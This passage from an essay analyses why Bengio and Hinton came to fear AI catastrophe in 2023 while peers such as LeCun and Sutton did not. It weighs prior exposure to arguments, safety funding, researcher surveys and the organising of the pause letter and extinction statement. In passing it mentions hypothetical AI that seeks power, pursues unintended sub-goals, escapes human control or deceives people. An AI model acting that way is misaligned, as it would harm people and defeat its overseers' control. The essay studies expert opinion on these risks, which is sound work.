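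He had read books by Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tegmark, but their hypothetical scenarios of runaway AI did not seem particularly plausible to him. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he said. He thought their supporters were deliberately using fear to shift the range of opinions that people regard as respectable. He also said that Bengio and Hinton had given no worthwhile arguments, and that he was extremely disappointed in both.

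Sutton's claim that there is "no argument" is too strong. Russell's coffee robot is an argument with premises a critic can examine, and it concerns a reward-maximising machine, which is Sutton's own subject. His complaint makes more sense as a claim about probability. The books he read rely heavily on stories in which each step is possible, which does not show that the whole sequence is likely.

Sutton also differs from Hinton over values. He has argued that people should prepare for machines to succeed them rather than resist it. Hinton fears that a better form of intelligence will "replace us," a prospect that is less frightening to someone who regards machines as humanity's successors. Sutton was also less impressed by language models than Hinton was. He has called them a dead end because they learn from text that people wrote rather than from their own experience.

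Sutton's technical background doesn't explain his scepticism. Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with him, signed the extinction statement. David Silver of Google DeepMind, a former doctoral student of Sutton's, also signed it. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players.

### Bengio's colleagues in Montreal

Several people at Mila, Bengio's institute, saw him change his mind and publicly disagreed. In July 2023 three of its affiliates, Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, published *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They argued that a rogue AI was unlikely in the near future and that human attention is limited. They feared that making extinction a global priority would lead to overbearing regulation and distract people from the harm AI was already doing.

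That September, Richards suggested that newly worried researchers had given too much weight to their surprise at the latest models. This challenges the capability shock as a reason for alarm. Surprise shows that a person's earlier forecast was wrong, but not by how much, and an embarrassed forecaster may overcorrect. Bengio had reasons beyond surprise, but Richards could reasonably ask whether they justified so large a change in Bengio's forecast within a few months.

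Richards also disliked the way some worried people attached confidence intervals to guesses. He compared them to palaeontologists who hold a poll on the colour of a dinosaur and treat the result as knowledge. He had noticed the habit in mainstream researchers who had recently become concerned, and attributed it to their reading of authors from the rationalist movement, an online community to which Yudkowsky belongs. Bengio's forecast of 5 to 20 years "with 90% confidence" is an example. If Richards is right, contact with the movement shaped how these researchers expressed their concern, though they may have started reading its authors only after the models made them concerned.

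Richards thought AI research was where climate science had been in the 1970s, before the data were clear. He said he would make safety a priority if the evidence became as strong as it was for climate change around 2000, and he would have supported a statement that extinction was something "researchers need to consider". Bengio held a similar position in the years before ChatGPT. The two men worked at the same institute and could use the same models, but only Bengio changed his position in 2023.

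### Douglas Hofstadter, and people who change their minds later

The comparison still lacks anyone who saw the models without having heard the arguments. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, looks like a candidate. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, confidently answered nonsensical questions and had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. A year later he told a podcast that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought machines with human abilities were very far off, but now he expected them to surpass people soon. He said he thought about it every day, and that it frightened and depressed him.

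Hofstadter is not known to have received money from AI safety funders, so his change of mind is further evidence that academics could come to fear catastrophe without a grant. But he had met the arguments long before 2023. In 2006 he spoke at a Stanford conference on the prospect of superhuman AI, as did Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He had also been afraid since at least 2014, when he told a group of Google engineers that he was terrified, according to a 2019 book by Mitchell, his former doctoral student.

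At that time Hofstadter mostly feared that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be easy to mechanise, which would make the human mind less profound than he had believed. Some of this fear, which is different from a fear of extinction, remained in 2023. The models shortened his timeline, as they did Hinton's, but he had been anxious about where AI was heading for at least nine years. Mitchell knew his fears well enough to open her book with them, and she still took the other side in Toronto.

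Academics who became alarmed later can't fill this gap. By 2025, when AI systems were producing notable results in mathematics and computer science, newspapers had been discussing extinction for two years. A professor who became alarmed after seeing those results would be evidence that capabilities matter, but would almost certainly have already heard the argument that AI could cause extinction. Some of the academics with the most reason to be struck by such results, including Aaronson, Moshe Vardi (a theoretical computer scientist) and Jacob Tsimerman (a mathematician), had already signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, so AI's later progress in their fields can't have first persuaded them to take the risk seriously.

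### What the cases rule out

| Person | Prior exposure | Safety grant | Reaction to the models | Public position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Krueger, Asilomar, Russell's book | Shared $1.6 million | Expected human-level AI much sooner | Alarmed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | The 2015 letter, a talk with Bostrom | None known | Expected human-level AI much sooner | Alarmed |
| Joelle Pineau | Interest in Bengio's safety research | Shared $800,000 | Sees no realistic path to AI domination | Calls alarm irresponsible |
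| Doina Precup | Interest in Bengio's safety research | Shared $800,000 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Yann LeCun | The 2015 letter, Asilomar, debate with Russell | None known | Useful, but no path to human-level AI | Dismisses the risk |
| Richard Sutton | Books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark; Bengio's request | None known | A dead end | Sees no argument for alarm |
| Blake Richards | Colleague of Bengio at Mila | None known | Thinks others overreacted | Worth research, not a global priority |
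| Douglas Hofstadter | Conference with Bostrom and Yudkowsky | None known | Expected machines to eclipse people soon | Frightened |
| Melanie Mitchell | Hofstadter's fears, public debate | None known | Fundamentally limited | Sees no risk in the foreseeable future |

Money was neither sufficient nor necessary for fear of catastrophe. Pineau had a grant and stayed calm, while Hinton and Hofstadter became frightened without one. These cases contradict the claim that safety funders simply bought the opinions of senior academics.

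More capable models were not sufficient either, even for people who knew the arguments. LeCun and Sutton knew the arguments and had seen the models, yet remained unmoved. Both the arguments and the models may have been needed to produce the alarm, but something else must have determined who became alarmed.

The most likely explanation is that the alarmed researchers believed both that the new models were a big step towards human-level AI and that people might fail to control it. Bengio and Hinton held both beliefs by spring 2023. LeCun, Sutton and Mitchell rejected the first, and LeCun also rejected the second. This explanation is partly circular, because someone who holds both beliefs is already close to being alarmed. But it does show where persuasion could have worked. A book such as Russell's could have affected the second belief years in advance, but only the models, or a person's theory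 about them, could have changed the first much.

The cases can't show whether prior exposure was necessary, because everyone in the table had some. Hinton comes closest to an exception, but he had talked to Bostrom.

### Hand-picked cases, jobs and temperament

The table includes only people who spoke up, and journalists and debate organisers look for professors with strong opinions. It therefore has few people like Precup, who may well be more typical. Public positions are also a crude measure of what people think. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement, but two days after its release he wrote that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements" (Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*). He thought catastrophic risk was worth worrying about, mainly because AI and robots can affect the physical world directly, but he expected people to see new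 dangers coming long before they arrived.

The list of signers also depends on whom the organisers could reach. At least eight AI scientists at the University of Toronto signed besides Hinton. They may have found the same arguments convincing, been influenced by one another, or known someone who was collecting names.

Employment is a more serious complication. LeCun and Pineau both worked for Meta in 2023, and a company that builds AI has reasons to dislike talk of extinction. But the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which also build AI, signed. A research scientist and a marketing director at Meta signed too, so Meta did not keep all of its staff from doing so.

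LeCun and Pineau have both since left Meta and kept their opinions. LeCun left after Meta drew his laboratory into short-term product goals and there was talk of restricting what it could publish. In 2026 he still said that language models were "simply not a path to human-level intelligence", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Pineau joined Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had called debates about human extinction an "absurd use of our time" in June 2023 (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*). She had dismissed the same debates that month, about two years before she took the job.

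Both now have commercial interests. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is based on the view that language models will not be enough, and Cohere's customers want reliable software more than warnings about superintelligence. Bengio's explanation for his own delay, that people avoid thoughts that threaten their work, could apply to both. It could also apply to safety researchers, whose work matters more if the danger is real.

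Temperament is the hardest influence to assess. In a discussion published by the Rotman School of Management, Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher who has known Hinton for a long time, was asked whether Hinton's warnings gave him pause. He called Hinton "an anarchist from way back and a bit other-worldly" and warned against reading too much into what he says. Domingos also has a substantive reason to be calm, because he expects human-level AI eventually but thinks it is still very far off. Hinton's temperament presumably hadn't changed, so it can't explain why he changed his mind when he did, but it might help explain why the same models worried him but not Domingos.

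## Did AI researchers as a group shift when the models arrived?

Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, AI researchers came to expect human-level AI about 13 years sooner, but their typical estimate of the chance that it would lead to something like human extinction stayed at 5%. Both findings come from large surveys, which have an advantage over comparisons of well-known professors because journalists and debate organisers did not pick the participants.

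### Three surveys

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked nearly the same questions of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group emailed about 20,000 researchers in October 2023, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Bengio took part and agreed to be thanked by name.

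The 2022 survey ran from June to August, a few months before ChatGPT came out. It had 738 participants and a 17% response rate, according to the paper's 2025 journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. It covered only two conferences, and the 2023 survey added four other venues. But in 2023, researchers from the original two answered much like everyone else. The 2016 survey was smaller, with 259 answers to the question about when human-level AI would arrive, and had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 survey.

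AI Impacts defined human-level AI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Participants estimated when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone chose to use the machines. They then assumed that such AI would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

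| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every job | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

### The date moved

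The date by which AI researchers expected human-level AI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would produce this kind of pattern, and Bengio and Hinton also shortened their timelines.

Other answers changed less. The date by which researchers saw a 10% chance of human-level AI moved only from 2029 to 2027. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. On average, researchers expected these one year sooner than before, but they expected 11 of them later. They already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates had less room to move than a date in 2060.

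The dates also depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 half the participants gave the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability, such as 50%, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Asking about every job instead of every task adds almost 70 years, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. These differences are larger than the shift around ChatGPT, but they don't explain it, because AI Impacts used the same mix of wordings in both years.

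Calling 2047 the typical researcher's forecast is also slightly wrong. Grace and colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve of probability over time, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) instead took the median curve and combined the questions about tasks and jobs, which gave a date of 2073. Adamczewski was unsure that the median was the better choice, and reanalysed only the 2023 answers. The forecast date is therefore very uncertain, but there is good evidence that forecasts shifted.

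### The estimate of risk did not

Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. A median can stay the same while answers change, particularly when many people answer in round numbers, but the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

AI Impacts also asked more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5% in both years, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered this version in 2022, so the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 4. When AI Impacts asked specifically about people being unable to control AI, the median was 10% in both years.

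A change in who finished the survey could have hidden a small rise in estimates of risk. In 2022, 73% of participants finished, compared with 95% in 2023. If unconcerned people were more likely to quit partway through in 2022, that year's estimates were too high. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

Other surveys of similar researchers make the steady 5% look less precise. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey, conducted mainly in autumn 2019, of researchers who had published at the same two conferences. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

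AI researchers became more supportive of safety work, but mostly before ChatGPT. The share who wanted society to give it higher priority rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. It rose by another 2 points in the following year, a change within the margin of error. The earlier rise coincided with both the conferences and grants and large advances in AI, so the surveys can't separate their effects.

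Grace and colleagues carried out the 2023 survey after the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. Researchers had by then heard famous colleagues say that AI was advancing faster than expected, so it is harder to credit the new timelines to the models alone. The timing also makes it more striking that the median estimate of risk did not rise, despite both the models and the warnings. In 2023, 55% of researchers still said that people's concerns about AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research, compared with 59% the year before.

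### Why a nearer date need not bring more fear

Counting from the date of each survey, the forecast time until human-level AI fell from about 38 years to 24. That should have alarmed anyone who thought it would take 30 years to learn how to control such AI. It should have made little difference to people who thought this would take 5 years, or who expected, as Yann LeCun does, that people would learn control while building the machines.

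Many researchers accepted that control was a real problem. In 2023 AI Impacts showed some of them a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine gives people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on now than the others, a view close to Bengio's in 2019.

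AI researchers were more confident that future systems would talk like experts than that they would seek power. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. About 81% of researchers thought it likely or very likely that some would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median researcher gave less than an even chance. Better chatbots are good evidence that AI will be able to talk like an expert, but little evidence that it will seek power.

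More capable models may therefore change when researchers expect human-level AI without changing whether they fear it. Most of Bengio and Hinton's colleagues saw the same progress and kept roughly the same estimate of the danger. This supports the view that the two became alarmed partly because they already doubted that people could control human-level AI.

Most of the surveys' questions about risk have no deadline, which limits this conclusion because the answers do not measure urgency. Someone who gave a 5% chance of extinction in both years, but now expected human-level AI in 2047 instead of 2060, could reasonably be more worried.

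Averages can also hide a large change in a small minority. If one researcher in 20 had raised their estimate from 5% to 50%, the mean would have risen by only 2.25 points and the median might not have moved. The answers to the direct question about extinction can't rule out a change of that size. The surveys are evidence against a field-wide rise in alarm, but they are compatible with a few dozen senior academics having changed their minds as completely as Bengio did.

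### Do researchers who know the arguments worry more?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those contacted. Two-thirds were academics. They rated their familiarity with several AI safety ideas, including instrumental convergence, the technical name for the argument about sub-goals that Russell's coffee robot illustrates. Of the experts, 63% had never heard the term or had only heard of it.

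People who knew the ideas better were more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

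Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about its risks, as Bengio did in spring 2023. That would produce the same correlation even if reading changed nobody's mind.

Field's choice of participants may explain much of the correlation. Most of the safety researchers in the sample, who made up about 9% of it, came from a fellowship in AI safety that also funded the survey. People in that job know the terms and are concerned about the risks almost by definition. Suppose that knowing the terms made no difference within any profession, and that safety researchers differed from everyone else by *f* points in familiarity and *b* points in belief. If *p* is their share of the sample and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of answers, including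 them would produce a correlation of size

*p*(1 − *p*) × *f* × *b* / (*s*₁ × *s*₂).

In Field's figures, *p* is 0.09, *b* is about 1.7 and *s*₂ is about 1.2. If we guess that *f* is 2 and *s*₁ is 1.3, the result is about 0.18, which is most of the 0.23 that Field found.

A sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue the opposite, that fear comes from ignorance of how AI works. The most concerned experts knew slightly less about standard machine learning. Neither correlation shows whether the experts' knowledge or their views came first.

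Field also ran an experiment, which can answer this better. Each participant answered questions about AI risk before and after reading a randomly chosen text. Three of the texts warned about technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not enough to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is very different from years of arguing with a worried student.

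Audiences can be strongly self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk at Harvard gave a median estimate of around 50% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment before it began, ten times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. Someone who surveyed them only afterward might have concluded that the speakers had caused their alarm.

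### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Open Philanthropy, the funder whose influence is in dispute, paid for the 2023 survey, which is the best evidence on whether AI researchers fear catastrophe. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* pointed to AI Impacts' effective altruist donors and said its survey questions encouraged alarm. Thomas Dietterich, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, read the questions and declined to take part because they required him to assume that human-level AI will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without describing how it might happen.

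Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that money for this work was easy to find, so she had little reason to please donors. Much of the money went to participants, and payment attracts people who don't care about the subject. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and participants answered 96% of the questions they saw. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people already worried about AI can't have produced that figure.

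Grace's reply deals well with the charge that alarmed researchers skewed the results. Dietterich's objection is also weaker than it looks, since the direct question about extinction did not require respondents to assume human-level AI, and the median answer was still 5%. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because Grace concedes that it isn't clear what researchers had in mind and that many may have been thinking of disasters other than literal extinction.

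The number may also be unreliable. In a separate study that Grace discusses, members of the public gave far lower probabilities of extinction after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that researchers used to working with numbers would react as strongly, but nobody has tested this on them.

These problems affect the 5% figure more than the comparison between years. A question that exaggerates fear should do so in both 2022 and 2023, unless the publicity in between changed how people read the question. The results also did not help any donors who may have hoped to show alarm spreading through the field.

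Senior academics are somewhat underrepresented in the sample. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher. But seniority made little difference to the answers about risk.

### What researchers worry about unprompted

A team at University College London avoided mentioning extinction when it surveyed AI researchers. Karanam, a member of the team, says that it asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?", and describes their answers as "a very different story" from headlines about existential threats. AI Impacts criticises this survey for its 4% response rate. In any case, the two results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still name disinformation as their main worry because it is already happening.

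*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar spread of concerns among 272 experts, who each chose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power, with 23.5%. These experts specialised in AI risks, so their answers may not match those of ordinary machine learning researchers. The five-year limit also leaves out most of the period in which people expect human-level AI.

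AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results by late 2025, so its published surveys can't show whether later models changed researchers' estimates of risk.

In autumn 2023, Bengio told Lovely that about 0.1% of people in machine learning used to pay attention to existential risk and "maybe now it's 5%", and laughed. If he meant taking the risk seriously when asked, his figures were far too low, since half the researchers in the 2016 survey already gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. But a researcher could give that answer on an anonymous form without ever having raised the subject with a colleague. If Bengio meant actively thinking about the risk, he may have been roughly right about 2023, when 10.3% of researchers said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

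## Did philanthropy turn private worry into public influence?

Philanthropy did more to publicise Bengio's and Hinton's warnings than to cause their worry. The Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter of March 2023, and the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement that May. Open Philanthropy had funded both non-profits, but by 2023 it was funding only the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute relied on other donors.

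### Who wrote the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signers learned of it only when asked to sign. Bengio therefore did more than sign the letter, though the institute does not explain what he contributed.

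Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says he never expected the letter to bring about an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that there had been "a huge amount of pent up anxiety" about AI, but that people kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". He said his main goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. By then, six months had passed without a pause, so he had a reason to claim a different goal. But his account fits the institute's promotion in May of a statement that proposed no particular policy.

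Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and people maliciously added names that didn't belong. The institute then improved its checks, and by 31 March it counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signers. The signers had varied reasons. Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, told The Logic that he signed because he was worried about job losses and about companies taking people's data without consent. He considers the idea that AI will wipe out humanity unscientific.

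### Who organised the extinction statement

Krueger, the former student who had argued with Bengio about AI risk in 2015, says the extinction statement began with him. He had feared extinction since before the Future of Life Institute existed, so the idea came from an academic with a long-standing worry and not from a donor. The Center for AI Safety turned the statement into international news.

The statement was only 22 words long. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, wanted people to be able to sign even if they disagreed about the details of the risk or what to do about it. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a menu of 30 proposals "dilutes the message". The organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed. The Center for AI Safety confirmed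 each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false names that had appeared on the pause letter.

Hinton had left Google at the start of that month and was already giving interviews about the danger, so he had a public audience before the statement. The statement showed that others shared his concern.

The organisers also used Hinton's and Bengio's names to recruit others. In late May Tegmark sent Brena an email with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei", asking him to help "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks". Brena declined after some thought. He found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19, and felt that "something was off". He didn't know that Open Philanthropy had funded both organisations, and told The Logic that such links deserved more scrutiny.

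### Speaking up without changing one's mind

The organisers say they brought out worry that already existed. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a "handful of doomers". He and Tegmark both had an interest in saying this, because a campaign looks better if it helps people express their own views than if it tells them what to say. But independent evidence supports the claim. Months before ChatGPT, almost half the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If Krueger is right that the subject was taboo, few of them had said so to their colleagues.

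A joint statement can get people like these to speak up without changing their opinions. Suppose that ten professors each think extinction is a serious risk, but each will say so only if at least three others do. Nobody will go first, so all ten stay silent, and each may believe that the other nine disagree. If an organiser collects their names privately and publishes them together, all ten voice their concern publicly.

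The Center for AI Safety said it aimed partly to create common knowledge, meaning that people know something and also know that others know it. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, it said it hoped to bring extinction further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can express without losing respect. One signer later commented on the announcement that ChatGPT had made it respectable to say AI could become very capable, and that the statement had done the same for existential risk.

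Another commenter was frustrated that the centre had stopped publishing new signatures at least a day before the announcement. The commenter argued that most academics would never work with Hinton and would have found it more useful to know who at their own university had signed. If so, the statement did more to impress the public than to help worried academics find one another.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

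Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a $5.16 million grant to the center in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Open Philanthropy had almost certainly started considering this grant before the launch, so it wasn't reacting to the alarm that followed. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) lists another $1.4 million in February 2023 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) records a third grant, of about $4 million, in April, the month before the statement.

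| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | August 2015 | $1,186,000 | Research grants for academics |
| Future of Life Institute | 2016 to 2020 | $726,000 in five grants | General support |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| Center for AI Safety | February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop, prizes |
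| Center for AI Safety | April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | About a year of operating costs |

None of these grants was specifically for the extinction statement, but about $9.2 million of the money that came before it was general support, which the centre could spend as it saw fit. The statement was only one sentence long, but finding hundreds of signers, checking their names and dealing with the world's press took staff, whom Open Philanthropy was helping to pay. It is fair to say that philanthropy helped pay for the statement, though there is no sign that the funder asked for it.

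Open Philanthropy later wrote that its "early commitment to AI safety" had contributed to greater awareness of the risks, and mentioned the headlines about the statement. Funders like to claim successes, but this claim is modest because it concerns public awareness, not what Hinton or Bengio believed.

Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) calls the October award an "exit grant", which means Open Philanthropy was preparing to stop funding the centre less than five months after the centre's greatest publicity success. Open Philanthropy gave no reason, but a funder that mainly wanted headlines would have had good reason to continue.

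The Future of Life Institute had much weaker financial ties to Open Philanthropy, which made six grants to it. The first and largest was for the 2015 research programme, and the last, in 2020, was for educational materials about the risks of AI, according to Good Ventures. The five smaller grants totalled $726,000. The institute spent about $5.4 million on its own programmes in 2023, according to its *2023 financial statement*, so those five grants together would have covered less than two months of that spending.

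Most of the institute's money came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who made a very large donation in 2021. The institute gave $373 million to other charitable organisations in 2022, when its donors gave less than $22,000, so it must have been giving away earlier gifts. Buterin's donation, rather than one from Dustin Moskovitz, helped pay for the pause letter.

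### Money that came after the warnings

Funders have since supported both Bengio and Hinton. Open Philanthropy gave Mila $2 million over two years for AI safety research, or $1 million a year, compared with $600,000 under the 2017 grant. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer kinds of AI. Goldman reports that LawZero's backers include the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In January 2026 Good Ventures gave $700,000 to support Hinton's public work on AI safety, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026).

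A gift in 2026 can't have changed anyone's mind in 2023. The hope of future money might have, but Hinton gave up a job at Google more than two and a half years before the gift, and Bengio already had plenty of funding for other research. It is much more likely that the funders chose the two men because they were already worried. Someone who looked only at the 2026 grants, which connect both men to Moskovitz and Tuna's money, could easily conclude that the money had caused their worry.

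Money that arrives after someone forms a belief can still affect how much they do about it. The university says the gift lets Hinton pick the most productive and important events and conversations. But he already had a huge audience by then, having won a Nobel Prize, appeared on 60 Minutes and Jon Stewart's podcast, and shared a stage with Senator Bernie Sanders. LawZero probably makes more difference to Bengio than the gift does to Hinton, because it is an organisation devoted to Bengio's own approach.

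Money might also make it harder for a person to return to his earlier view. If Bengio decided that the danger was remote, LawZero would lose much of its purpose, and some of its backers would probably lose interest. It is hard to tell whether a scientist keeps an opinion for the sake of funding or for good reasons.

Bengio has become less gloomy since he founded LawZero. He told Goldman in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He believes he can build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would make honest predictions about the world but have no goals of its own, and so no reason to deceive anyone. People could use it to oversee more dangerous systems. Someone paid to spread fear would be unlikely to say this. But his optimism isn't independent of his funders' money either, since they pay him to develop the solution he now believes in.

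Hinton calls philanthropy "very important for AI safety right now", but sees it as a problem that philanthropists have to fund most of the work. He estimates that companies put 99% of their investment into making models smarter and 1% into safety.

### The case that a funded network manufactured the alarm

The critics' argument does not require that anyone paid Hinton or Bengio to speak, because donors' money could have distorted the debate without changing any scientist's opinion. AI scientists disagreed about the danger in 2023. Organisations with rich donors found the alarmed ones, gathered their signatures and presented them to journalists and politicians, while the sceptics had to find their own audience. Nobody approached Richard Sutton, for example, about the extinction statement. The public heard that hundreds of experts feared extinction, but not how many experts did not share that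 fear.

The same money supported much more than the two letters. The Logic reported that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, that Holden Karnofsky had once sat on OpenAI's board, and that the funder was paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate and government departments. It also found that most of the organisations behind the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 had links to effective altruism. By then Hinton and Bengio had both signed another open letter, and Bengio was to chair an international study of AI's risks.

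In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp give an example of how such a network could influence policy. One of Open Philanthropy's fellows, Max Katz, joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich then became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI. Katz had the kind of access to a senator that lobbyists usually pay for, though this doesn't prove that he changed Heinrich's views.

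The organisers were pleased with their influence on governments. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) welcomes stronger European AI rules, hearings in the US Congress, and the UK summit, where 28 countries acknowledged that advanced AI might do catastrophic harm. Tegmark told Albergotti that politicians suddenly felt comfortable asking about the subject. Because the institute presents these events as signs of success, its critics can reasonably ask who gave it the power to help bring them about.

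There is also a statistical problem with lists of names. When an email invites someone to "join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei", some recipients will sign out of respect for Hinton and Bengio. Their signatures then add little to what the two men had already said. If *n* people estimate a risk and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, the average of their estimates is only as reliable as the average of

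*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent estimates. For 350 signers and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about 10. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much the signers influenced one another. The same discount applies to sceptics who take their lead from Yann LeCun.

Other critics object to what the alarm pushed aside. Müller and Spielkamp argue that preventing extinction looks like a neutral goal because everyone shares it, but that it draws attention and money away from present harms and from democratic choices about what AI is for. They also think the fear suits AI companies, because investors lose nothing by worrying about extinction. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Some of Hinton's former colleagues were angry that he hadn't spoken up when Google's AI ethics researchers lost their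 jobs after writing about harm to marginalised groups.

Amir Hajian, a vice-president at the Toronto company Arteria AI, told The Logic that the warnings looked like a way for big technology companies to "build a moat". Strict safety rules are expensive to follow, and small competitors might not be able to afford them.

### The replies

Bengio told The Logic that he did not identify as an effective altruist and had no affiliation with either of the non-profits behind the two letters. He called his work on the open letters essential to protecting democracy and humanity against AI's "immediate and potential threats". His answer fits his public disagreement with long-termism that spring. But it left out that he had advised the Future of Life Institute on the pause letter, and he didn't directly answer The Logic's question about whether effective altruist ideas had influenced him. The institute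 has since become a backer of LawZero, so he could not distance himself from it as easily today.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said it had received no funding from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism. The grants database supports his claim about funding. He said the institute had contacted people about the extinction statement because it shared the statement's goal of reducing the risks from an unchecked race to build powerful AI.

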